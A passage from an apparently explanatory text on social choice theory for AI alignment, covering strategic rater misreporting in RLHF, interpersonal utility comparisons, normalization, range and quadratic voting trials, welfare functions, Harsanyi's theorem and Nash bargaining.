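| b | (¾, 0) | ¾ | 0 | ¾ |

If both raters are honest, the model gives answer a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their apparent reward for a falls to zero. The apparent totals are now ½ for a and ¾ for b, so the model gives b. This raises rater 1's true reward by ¼ and reduces rater 2's to zero. With more raters, one strategic rater can still make the trained model almost worthless in the worst case.

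Preventing strategic misreporting can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is at most 1%. This happens because such a method must either follow one fixed rater, whose favourite answer may be useless to the others, or choose between two fixed answers, which may be useless to nearly everyone.

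Their proposed method gives up exact strategy-proofness. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A rater's possible gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(d/n), so it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. If the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, the loss of average reward is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

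√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The √(d/k) part arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The other part comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this part constant. The guarantees also assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for language because more thorough answers are usually longer.

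Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) return to random dictatorship in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but their model always chooses between two options. They show that a single model that varies its answers in the right proportions can match, or come arbitrarily close to, the expected welfare of drawing a rater at random for each question. Honest reporting is then every rater's best strategy. A majority vote on each question would also be strategy-proof because there are only two options, but this no longer holds when a model can choose among many replies.

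Random dictatorship has no worst-case welfare guarantee here. Suppose 60 users would each gain 1 point from some behaviour and 40 would each lose 5. The behaviour does more harm than good, but random dictatorship adopts it 60% of the time, and a median rule always adopts it. Neither rule gives extra weight to people who care more, so neither rewards people for exaggerating how much they care. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, because such lopsided conflicts did not dominate. Some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

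Whether ordinary RLHF rewards lying depends partly on how the model uses its scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that reward fitting works like a Borda count, so raters can gain by misreporting. A model that always gave the highest-scoring reply could be manipulated with the trick of the 21 swapped ballots. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honesty is a rater's best strategy, even in ordinary RLHF, if the model instead varies its answers as the raters' choices vary and each rater always makes the same choice when shown the same answers. Real raters are less consistent, and one who would honestly choose an answer 70% of the time can gain influence by choosing it every time.

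Other proposals offer weaker guarantees against lying or rely on stronger assumptions. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method that only limits how much groups can gain by lying, though they still do best by naming their true first choice. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), honesty is always a best strategy, but the model has only two parties, who influence a system through repeated retraining.

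These results describe incentives, and people don't always act on their incentives. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) observes that whether they do depends on what they know about others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. A paid rater who never sees anyone else's answers has little to gain from lying. An organised campaign has more to gain, and it could use software to choose its lies. Faliszewski and Procaccia note that software agents have the patience and computing power to look for the best lie, and no moral obligation to be honest.

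## Comparing how much different people care

Even if all 100 users rank the replies honestly, their rankings leave out how much each of them cares. A developer who wants to take that into account needs a number for the strength of each person's preference, and a reason to think one person's numbers mean the same as another's.

### Utilities from gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose a user, Ana, likes a verdict (A) best, a survey of both sides (B) second and a refusal (C) least. We set her utility at 1 for A and 0 for C, then offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. We vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.7, her utility for B is 0.7. If her choices satisfy a few consistency axioms, she always picks the gamble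 with the higher expected utility.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. Utilities of 105 for A, 103.5 for B and 100 for C predict exactly the same choices. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit place zero differently and use degrees of different sizes.

This is harmless when only Ana is involved. But suppose Ben ranks the replies in the opposite order, with utilities of 1 for C, 0.4 for B and 0 for A, and the assistant should give the reply with the highest total utility.

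| Scales | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | B |
| Ana from 0 to 10, Ben from 0 to 1 | 10 | 7.4 | 1 | A |
| Ana from 0 to 1, Ben from 0 to 10 | 1 | 4.7 | 10 | C |

Every row describes the same two people. Moving Ana's zero would raise all three totals equally without changing the winner, but the size of her unit relative to Ben's determines which option wins. The zero does matter for judging which of the two is worse off.

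Some critics doubt that gambles measure strength of preference even within one person. Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that these utilities reflect only people's attitudes to gambling. Ana's 0.7 might mean that she finds B nearly as good as A, or just that she dislikes risk.

### Robbins's doubt and two replies

Ana's and Ben's choices cannot show which row of the table is right. Lionel Robbins argued that nothing else can either, because people observe their own satisfaction directly but see only what others say and do. In a comment from 1938, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's system because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not think science could prove the man wrong. On this view, counting people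 as equally capable of happiness is an ethical assumption. An article in Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not dismiss comparisons of different people's satisfaction as meaningless. He also thought his dispute with other economists made little practical difference.

The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people make these comparisons all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend they think would enjoy it most. They are sometimes wrong, but a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless. If a group claims to love a very esoteric form of abstract art that does not move him, he may never find out whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

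*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) adds that rough comparisons are often enough. If Zara is healthy and safe and Juan is dying of haemorrhagic fever, hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off, and decisions about disaster relief or emergency medicine rarely need more precision than that. A rough comparison would also be enough for an assistant choosing between a reply that could injure some users and one that would only bore the rest. It helps little when Ana and Ben lead similar lives and just want different replies, which is probably far more common.

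### Preferring to be somebody else

Harsanyi also proposed a more ambitious way to compare people's utilities. Let A be a person's circumstances and R everything that shapes their tastes, including genes, education and experience. Their utility is then a function V(A, R). Since R covers all the differences between people, V is the same for everybody, and anyone who knew it could compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Harsanyi admitted that we know V only very imperfectly.

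Philosophers usually develop this idea in terms of *extended preferences*, preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Their ordinary preferences include no comparison between the two of them. But Makena may also prefer being Makena and eating meat, with Makena's tastes, to being Laurence and eating fish, with Laurence's tastes. A full ranking of such lives compares people's levels of well-being, and a ranking of gambles over them also gives a common unit of well-being.

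This works smoothly only if everyone has the same extended preferences. Harsanyi believed they do, but Greaves and Lederman argue that they don't. Two fully informed and rational people could agree about what causes everyone's tastes and still disagree about whether a life of scholarship is better than a life of comfort. Somebody then has to combine their extended preferences, which raises the original aggregation problem again.

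Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine a rule proposed by the philosopher Matthew Adler, which counts one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. If even one person thinks education is a curse, this rule can't rank an educated life above an otherwise identical uneducated one. In any large population, almost no two lives would be comparable.

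Other rules have the same problem. Greaves and Lederman prove that a rule gives everybody this kind of veto if it satisfies the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), treats people equally, never produces intransitive strict comparisons and can handle sufficiently varied preferences. The result closely resembles the oligarchy theorem for voting, and it holds even if the rule is allowed to leave some lives unranked.

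They think the best way out is to give up IIA, but they would not use the Borda count. Anyone willing to give that much weight to positions in a ranking could compare the positions in Makena's and Laurence's ordinary rankings, without using extended preferences. They suggest looking instead for a version of Kemeny's rule that works with utilities. In their other paper, they are more pessimistic about the whole approach. They argue that a theory built on extended preferences must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave most lives incomparable, or accept an odd and ungrounded connection between preferences and well-being.

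### Scaling everyone to the same size

A developer who can't find out how Ana's unit compares with Ben's can still choose a convention. A *normalization* rescales each person's utilities so that some statistic is the same for everybody. *Range normalization* sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1:

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

*Variance normalization* divides by the standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean:

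(u(x) − mean u) / σ

Range and variance normalization can pick different winners. Suppose there are four options, and 10 people have utilities (1, 0, 0, 0) while 11 people have (0, 1, 1, 0). Everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so under range normalization the second and third options tie at 11, ahead of the first option's 10. The standard deviation is about 0.433 for each of the 10 people and 0.5 for each of the 11. Under variance normalization, the first option therefore wins with 10/0.433, or about 23.1, against 11/0.5, or 22.0, for the second and third (leaving out the means, which shift all the totals equally).

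*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) makes the best-developed case for variance. It mostly discusses a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for people as for theories. The goal is to give each person or theory an "equal say", and the paper offers two arguments that variance does this.

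One argument for variance normalization is geometric. Someone who is indifferent between all the options doesn't affect which one has the highest total, so we can measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from indifference. If we treat the utilities as coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance to the nearest indifferent point is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example, this distance is about 0.87 for each of the 10 people and 1 for each of the 11, and variance normalization makes the two equal. But the argument depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest difference on any one option instead, the same reasoning supports range normalization.

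The second argument is about how much a person would expect to gain, by their own standards, from a little extra weight in the decision. If we measure this gain in the normalized units, only variance normalization makes it the same for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the two arguments together as tentative support for variance normalization.

They also think range normalization gives far too much power to anyone who rates every option as either best or worst. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if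 her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a serious weakness of variance normalization. The result depends on how many copies of an option are on the list. If somebody adds a duplicate of the first option, which had been winning in the example, both groups have a standard deviation of about 0.49, and the second option wins by 22.5 to 20.4. Duplicates don't affect range normalization, but a new extreme option does. If a fifth option is as far below zero for the 11 as their favourites are above it, and the 10 rate it at zero, then each of the 11 counts for half as much and the first option wins by 10 to 5.5.

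Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid much of this by normalizing over all the decisions a person might face, which also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. They concede this is much harder to apply. For example, nobody knows the spread of Ana's utilities over every reply an assistant might give her.

Equal influence is not the same as equal welfare, whichever statistic a developer picks. Greaves and Lederman point out that Kate may care much more about ice cream than John does. A method that makes the best and worst flavours equally far apart for both of them rules this out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on true comparisons. Equal influence can still be a fair way to settle a dispute when nobody knows the true comparison, or a way to stop people with extreme preferences from dominating.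 But a developer who uses it should not claim to have maximised users' welfare.

### Ballots that ask for intensity

Some ballots ask voters to rate options on a common scale. In *approval voting*, voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. In *range voting*, they give each option a score, say from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. *Majority judgment*, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed in the 2000s, elects the option with the highest median grade.

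Suppose 60 people mildly prefer option A to option B, and 40 have a preference for B that is three times as strong.

| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 6 | 5 |
| 40 people | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 480 | 540 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

Range voting elects B, which has the greater total support if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. But each of the 60 voters who prefer A can help it win by scoring A 10 and B 0. If everyone exaggerates like this, A wins by 600 to 400, and range voting becomes majority rule. With more options, a voter in a large electorate usually does best to give every option either the top or the bottom score, and if everyone does this, range voting becomes approval voting.

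Approval voting gives people less room to exaggerate, but the result depends on how many options each person approves. In the original example, the verdict wins with 40 approvals if each of the 100 users approves only a favourite, while setting out both sides wins with 100 if they all approve their top two.

Majority judgment resists exaggeration better. The 40 cannot help B by raising its score to 10 or lowering A's to 0, because neither change moves a median. Their honest scores can't elect B either, since a median gives no extra weight to people who care more. A voter can still gain by exaggerating if their honest grade is below a median they want to raise or above one they want to lower, and Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting applies to every kind of ballot.

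In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen (2015) notes that range voting would always choose the option with the highest total utility if people's scores matched their utilities, but few theorists trust it to do so because it is so easy to manipulate. He is less worried about strategic voting than most. In his models of commonly used voting rules, strategic voters elected the option with the highest total utility more often than sincere voters did, because broadly acceptable options attract more strategic votes than divisive ones. This result depends on how the models assign utilities and on what voters believe about each other.

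### Making strong votes expensive

*Quadratic voting* discourages people from exaggerating how much they care by charging more for each additional vote. A person who casts v votes on a question pays v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Suppose winning is worth u to a voter, and each vote raises the chance of winning by p. Casting v votes then yields an expected gain of p·u·v and costs v². The difference is greatest at

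v = p·u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Only a quadratic price has this property. If v votes cost v³, for instance, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many.

Suppose 60 people favor one side with intensity 1 and 40 favor the other with intensity 3. If one vote is worth buying at intensity 1 and three are worth buying at intensity 3, the 60 cast 60 votes and spend 1 credit each, while the 40 cast 120 votes and spend 9 credits each. The minority wins, as it should if the aim is the greatest total benefit.

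The assumption that p is the same for everyone is false. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) analysed a choice between two options in which each person knows only their own intensity, and intensities are drawn independently from a known range. They also assumed that people value money equally and calculate correctly, and that the outcome changes smoothly when the vote is very close. They proved that the expected welfare loss still shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

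How this happens depends on whether opinion leans one way. If the average intensity is zero, everyone buys votes very nearly in proportion to how much they care. Otherwise, most people still do, but there can be rare "extremists", people on the less favoured side with nearly the strongest feelings possible, who find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains one is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. The theorem is therefore reassuring for large electorates but guarantees little for small committees.

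Large electorates have a different problem. When opinion leans one way, the number of votes a typical person should buy also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so with a million voters it would be on the order of a millionth of a vote. Real people are unlikely to work this out, and anyone who overestimates their influence, or enjoys making a statement, could easily outweigh many who calculate correctly. The result would then reflect those errors and motives more than how strongly people care about the outcome.

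If people pay in money, wealth matters too. Someone to whom a dollar means a tenth as much will buy ten times as many votes for the same benefit. Pivato makes the same objection to other schemes in which people bid for policies. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, soften this objection by giving each voter a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid, though the rich can still buy more votes. They prove that when neither option is the favourite in advance, everyone is better off under this scheme than under majority voting.

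Most trials have avoided money by giving everyone the same number of credits to spread over many questions. Consider a person with 100 credits who cares about two issues with intensities 3 and 4. If a vote is equally likely to matter on both, that person does best to cast 6 and 8 votes. Someone with intensities of 30 and 40 would cast the same votes. Equal credits therefore work much like variance normalization. The votes show which issues matter most to each person, but not who has more at stake overall.

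Collusion is harder to prevent. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one each for a total of 10. Anyone who can recruit friends or open fake accounts gets votes for far fewer credits, so a company that polled its users this way would have to verify who they were.

### What happened in trials

The best-known political trial took place in Colorado in 2019, when bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million. Bloomberg's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reported that 41 Democrats in the state House each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and that none spent all their tokens on one bill. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), a bill on equal pay for women came first. The year before, each member had cast 15 equal votes, which left a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Chris Hansen, who ran the trial, thought the new tallies were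 much clearer.

Clearer tallies can still be inaccurate. Some major proposals, including a referendum on sports betting, got few votes, and Hansen thought this was because members expected them to pass anyway. That fits the formula, in which votes depend on p as well as u, but it means a low total may not show a lack of interest. Party leaders still decided what to fund, and they funded some low-ranked bills. The state Senate used ranked ballots instead, and the senator in charge found them more straightforward. In 2024 a judge ruled that the legislature's secret quadratic ballots had broken the state's open-meetings law.

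Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, asked people online about four California ballot propositions. They used the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections under quadratic voting and 10,000 under a system that gave everyone an extra vote to use on the proposition they cared about most. Both systems produced higher average welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting did slightly better on average, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake in total.

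*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, reports a trial in Brisbane that tested whether politicians respond better to quadratic surveys than to ordinary ones with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers randomly assigned each suburb one of the two formats, sent councillors the results on ten issues and recorded how the councillors voted. Where residents' support was 10 percentage points higher, councillors' support was about 7.4 points higher with the quadratic survey and 7.1 with the ordinary one. With about 25 councillors, the trial could have detected only a large difference.

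## Social welfare functions: adding, prioritising and equalising

Even with everyone's utilities on one scale, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose an assistant serves two groups of equal size, and its developer can set it up in three ways. The table gives each group's utility under each setup.

| Setup | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
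| Q | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

P has the highest sum, Q the highest product and R the highest minimum. The rules are applied to the same numbers but differ in how far a gain to one group can make up for a loss to the other.

### Which changes of scale may matter

Sen built the standard framework for such rules in 1970. A *social welfare functional* takes a profile of utility functions, one per person, and returns a ranking of the alternatives. Some features of the utility numbers may be arbitrary, so Sen added an *invariance condition*, which requires the ranking to stay the same under every rescaling that changes only those features. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain the test behind this condition in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. A statement such as "Ana is better off than Ben" is meaningful only if it is true under all of these rescalings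 or false under all of them.

The best setup can change if we alter only group 2's scale.

| Change to group 2's numbers | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Multiply by 10 | R | Q | P |
| Add 10 | P | P | P |

Adding 10 to one group's numbers doesn't affect the ranking by sums, which depends only on gains and losses. The ranking by products depends only on ratios, so multiplying one group's numbers by 10 doesn't affect it, but the product needs a meaningful zero for each group. Bargaining theory, which has its own argument for the product, sets that zero at what each party would get without a deal. Both the addition and the multiplication can change the ranking by minimums, because it compares one group's level with the other's. Applying the same increasing transformation to both groups' numbers doesn't change that ranking. For example,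 taking the square root of every number leaves R with the highest minimum, but moves the highest sum from P to Q.

The more the numbers mean, the fewer rescalings a rule has to withstand, and the more rules are possible.

| Meaningful comparisons between people | Rescalings that must not matter | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | A separate multiple and shift for each person | Only dictatorships, given Arrow's other conditions |
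| Levels (who is better off) | One increasing transformation for everybody | Minimum, leximin |
| Units (who gains more) | One multiple for everybody, separate shifts | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels and units | One multiple and one shift for everybody | Sum, minimum, leximin |
| Levels, units and a true zero | One multiple for everybody, no shift | All of these, plus products and power means |

*Leximin* ranks alternatives by the position of the worst-off person, breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. Products and power means also require positive numbers.

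The first row applies even if everyone has utilities derived from gambles. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) lets the ranking of x and y depend only on people's utilities for x and y. If Ana's are 1 and 4, equally valid versions of her scale make them 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. The only usable information is that she prefers y, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Range and variance normalization avoid this result by using her utilities for other options, which violates IIA. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, concluded that without interpersonal comparisons there can be no ethical measure of inequality either.

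How well a developer can compare welfare between groups depends on what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to justify for felt happiness than for resources. A developer could count how often the assistant completes each group's tasks. This count has a true zero and a common unit, but completed tasks are only part of anyone's welfare.

All these rules also depend only on utilities. Blackorby and colleagues show that a rule must do so if it covers every possible profile, satisfies IIA, and ranks two alternatives equally whenever everybody is equally well off under both. Someone who thinks an assistant should not lie, even when the lie leaves everybody exactly as well off, has to reject one of these assumptions.

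### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for the sum comes from Harsanyi's 1955 essay *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His *aggregation theorem* has three premises:

1. Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks them by expected utility.
3. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

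It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that uses fruit. Ana likes apples, Ben likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. W(apple, strawberry) is society's utility when Ana gets an apple and Ben a strawberry, and every utility for coconuts is set to zero.

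1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Either way, Ana has an even chance of an apple and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so by premise 3 society is too.

2. By premise 2, the two tosses have the same expected utility for society, so ½W(apple, strawberry) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry). Society's utility from giving both people their fruit is therefore the sum of its utilities from giving each of them theirs alone.

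3. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, society must rank gambles over Ana's fruit exactly as she does. W(apple, coconut) is therefore Ana's utility for an apple times some positive weight. The same holds for Ben, so W is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur alongside any outcome for Ben, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly until 1992. The theorem is otherwise robust. Broome proved it for a different version of expected utility theory in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990). *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still nearly linear.

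To see what goes wrong with other rules, suppose society maximises the expected product of people's utilities. Ana and Ben can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. They both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But the product is 16 without the toss and 9 with it, whichever way the coin lands, so society rejects the option they both prefer. Society could instead multiply their expected utilities, which gives the toss a score of 25. But it would then rate the toss above both of its possible results, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

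### Diamond's fairness objection

The economist Peter Diamond thought that society should sometimes prefer a lottery between two equally good outcomes to either outcome for certain. He raised this objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's essay. In a later version of his example, Ana and Ben need the only available kidney equally, and giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other. If society maximises expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

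A common reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because a doctor picked somebody else. If unfair treatment is itself bad for Ben, the toss produces more total welfare than the doctor's choice, so society can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility. But Harsanyi's proof involves putting the same outcomes into different lotteries, and "lost a fair draw" cannot be the certain result of a doctor's decision. The reply is therefore a better defence of utilitarianism against the example than of the proof.

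Premise 3 is also less convincing when people prefer the same prospect only because they disagree about the probabilities.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, or how well people's lives go. Sen, like Arrow and Rawls, doubted that utilities derived from gambles measure welfare. If the numbers for P, Q and R are amounts of welfare, and everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, the sums of utility are about 4.46 for P, 4.65 for Q and 4.47 for R. Harsanyi's premises all hold, yet Q comes first even though P contains the most welfare. John Weymark later formalised this objection.

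Harsanyi replied that a society which uses these utilities for all its decisions gains nothing by refusing to call them welfare. Greaves quotes him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* calling the refusal an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". She thinks he missed Sen's point but was not confused. On her view, "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, much as "twice the size" could mean twice a box's height or twice its volume. We can use choices between gambles to settle the meaning. We can also ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better state, but that assumes the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

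If Greaves is right, Harsanyi did defend utilitarianism in as precise a sense as the term had. But this won't reassure anyone who fears that the sum neglects the badly off, because the choice of scale now decides how much priority they get. Specialists have not settled the dispute. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but did not think this feature rescued Harsanyi's interpretation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) responded to Sen by adding further assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem.

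Even on Sen's reading, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Suppose 5 units of welfare for certain are better for a person than a coin toss between 10 and 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, if it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, society must then prefer 5 each for two people over 10 for one and 0 for the other.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. With a weight of 1 for group 1 and 10 for group 2, R wins. Blackorby and colleagues derive equal weights by adding anonymity to a version of the theorem that covers many profiles, and Mongin (1994) proves a related result. But anonymity treats people's utilities as interchangeable, which requires a common scale, so the theorem does not remove the need for interpersonal comparisons.

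### One large loss against many small gains

Suppose every user of an assistant has a welfare of 100. A blunter style of answering would save each of 10,000 users a moment's irritation, worth 0.01 units of welfare. One vulnerable user would take it badly, and their welfare would fall to 20.

*Utilitarians* approve, because the gains add up to 100 units and the loss is 80. They argue that a unit of welfare is equally valuable whoever receives it. This view can still favour the poor, since an extra dollar usually does more for them. Critics object that the one person who is ruined has a far more serious complaint than any of the 10,000. Utilitarians can answer that societies accept such trades when they build fast roads, knowing that some people will die on them. They can also appeal to Harsanyi's third premise, since everyone can expect to gain about 0.002 units if nobody knows who the vulnerable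 user is. That argument fails if the user already knows, or if people reasonably refuse small risks of disaster.

*Prioritarianism* gives more weight to gains at lower levels of welfare. One version adds up w^r, where w is a person's welfare and r lies between 0 and 1. More generally, a *power mean* of n people's welfare is

((w₁^r + … + wₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

With r = 1, it ranks alternatives by the sum of people's welfare levels. As r approaches zero, it approaches the ranking by product, and as r falls without limit, it approaches the ranking by minimum. In the opening example, P wins if r is above about 0.64, R wins if r is below about −1.5, and Q wins in between.

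Under prioritarianism with r = ½, the blunter style is worse for 10,000 users but better for 12,000. The gains outweigh the loss once about 11,060 people gain, compared with 8,000 under the plain sum. So in this version, many tiny gains can still outweigh a disaster, but it takes more of them.

A harder case for prioritarianism involves only one person. Ana can have a welfare of 5 for certain or toss a coin for 16 or 0. Suppose the toss is better for her because its expected welfare is 8. A prioritarian who maximises the expected square root of welfare values the certain option at about 2.24 and the toss at 2, and so refuses her the toss, although nobody else is affected. The prioritarian can reply that Ana may end up with 0, and that what matters is how badly off people end up. Taking the square root of her expected welfare instead would respect her interests, but society would then no longer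 maximise expected utility.

Leximin rules out the blunter style, however many people gain, because it would create a new worst-off person. John Rawls endorsed leximin, though for basic goods such as rights and income rather than welfare. He argued that people who did not know their future position in society would try to make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of each position and maximise expected utility, which favours maximising the sum of welfare.

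Suppose one more user has a welfare of only 10, and the blunter style would raise it to 10.01. Under leximin, the change is then an improvement, although the vulnerable user still falls from 100 to 20. It would be an improvement even if the other 10,000 users also fell to 20. A defender can say that Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for single decisions, and that institutions rarely face such lopsided choices. But that defence would not cover a developer who applied leximin to every setting of an assistant.

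A compromise between the sum and leximin requires more information. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if levels and units are comparable but there is no true zero, only leximin and essentially utilitarian rules satisfy a short list of conditions. These are Arrow's conditions (with a slightly stronger Pareto principle), equal treatment of people, and requirements that the best-off person does not always get their way and that people indifferent between all the alternatives do not affect the ranking. Prioritarianism with square roots avoids this result only by relying on a true zero. Adding 10 to every number in the opening example changes the rule's choice from Q to P. A developer who uses this rule must therefore decide what zero welfare means for each user.

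## Bargaining, unanimity and vetoes

Bargaining theory sets the zero point of each group's utility at what the group would get if the parties failed to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to the set of utility pairs that two parties can reach together and the pair they get without a deal, now known as the *disagreement point*. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everybody's consent, while any one party can cause disagreement by refusing.

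The setups P, Q and R gave two groups of users utilities of (12, 1), (7, 4) and (5, 5). The groups can also agree on a lottery between setups, so every weighted average of these pairs is feasible too.

### Three solutions

Nash wanted a solution to meet four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible pair is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
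- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities makes no difference to the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one is still available, the parties stick with it.

Economists often call the last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Arrow's condition of that name. It concerns a shrinking set of options, whereas Arrow's concerns changes in people's rankings.

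Only one solution meets all four conditions. It maximises the product of the parties' gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ their utilities without one. If both groups would get 0 without a deal, the products are 12 for P, 28 for Q and 25 for R, so Nash's solution is Q. The proof works as follows:

1. Divide group 1's utilities by 7 and group 2's by 4, which scale invariance allows. Q becomes (1, 1), P about (1.71, 0.25) and R about (0.71, 1.25).
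2. No pair now adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and Q the rest would have a higher product than Q, and no feasible pair does.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to include every pair of non-negative utilities that adds up to at most 2. This set is symmetrical, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (1, 1).
4. Take the extra pairs away again. Since (1, 1) is still available, contraction independence makes it the solution of the original problem.

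Scale invariance means that nobody has to compare one group's utility with the other's. Arrow's theorem still doesn't apply to Nash's solution, because the comparison of P with Q also depends on a third outcome, disagreement, and Arrow's version of independence rules out such dependence.

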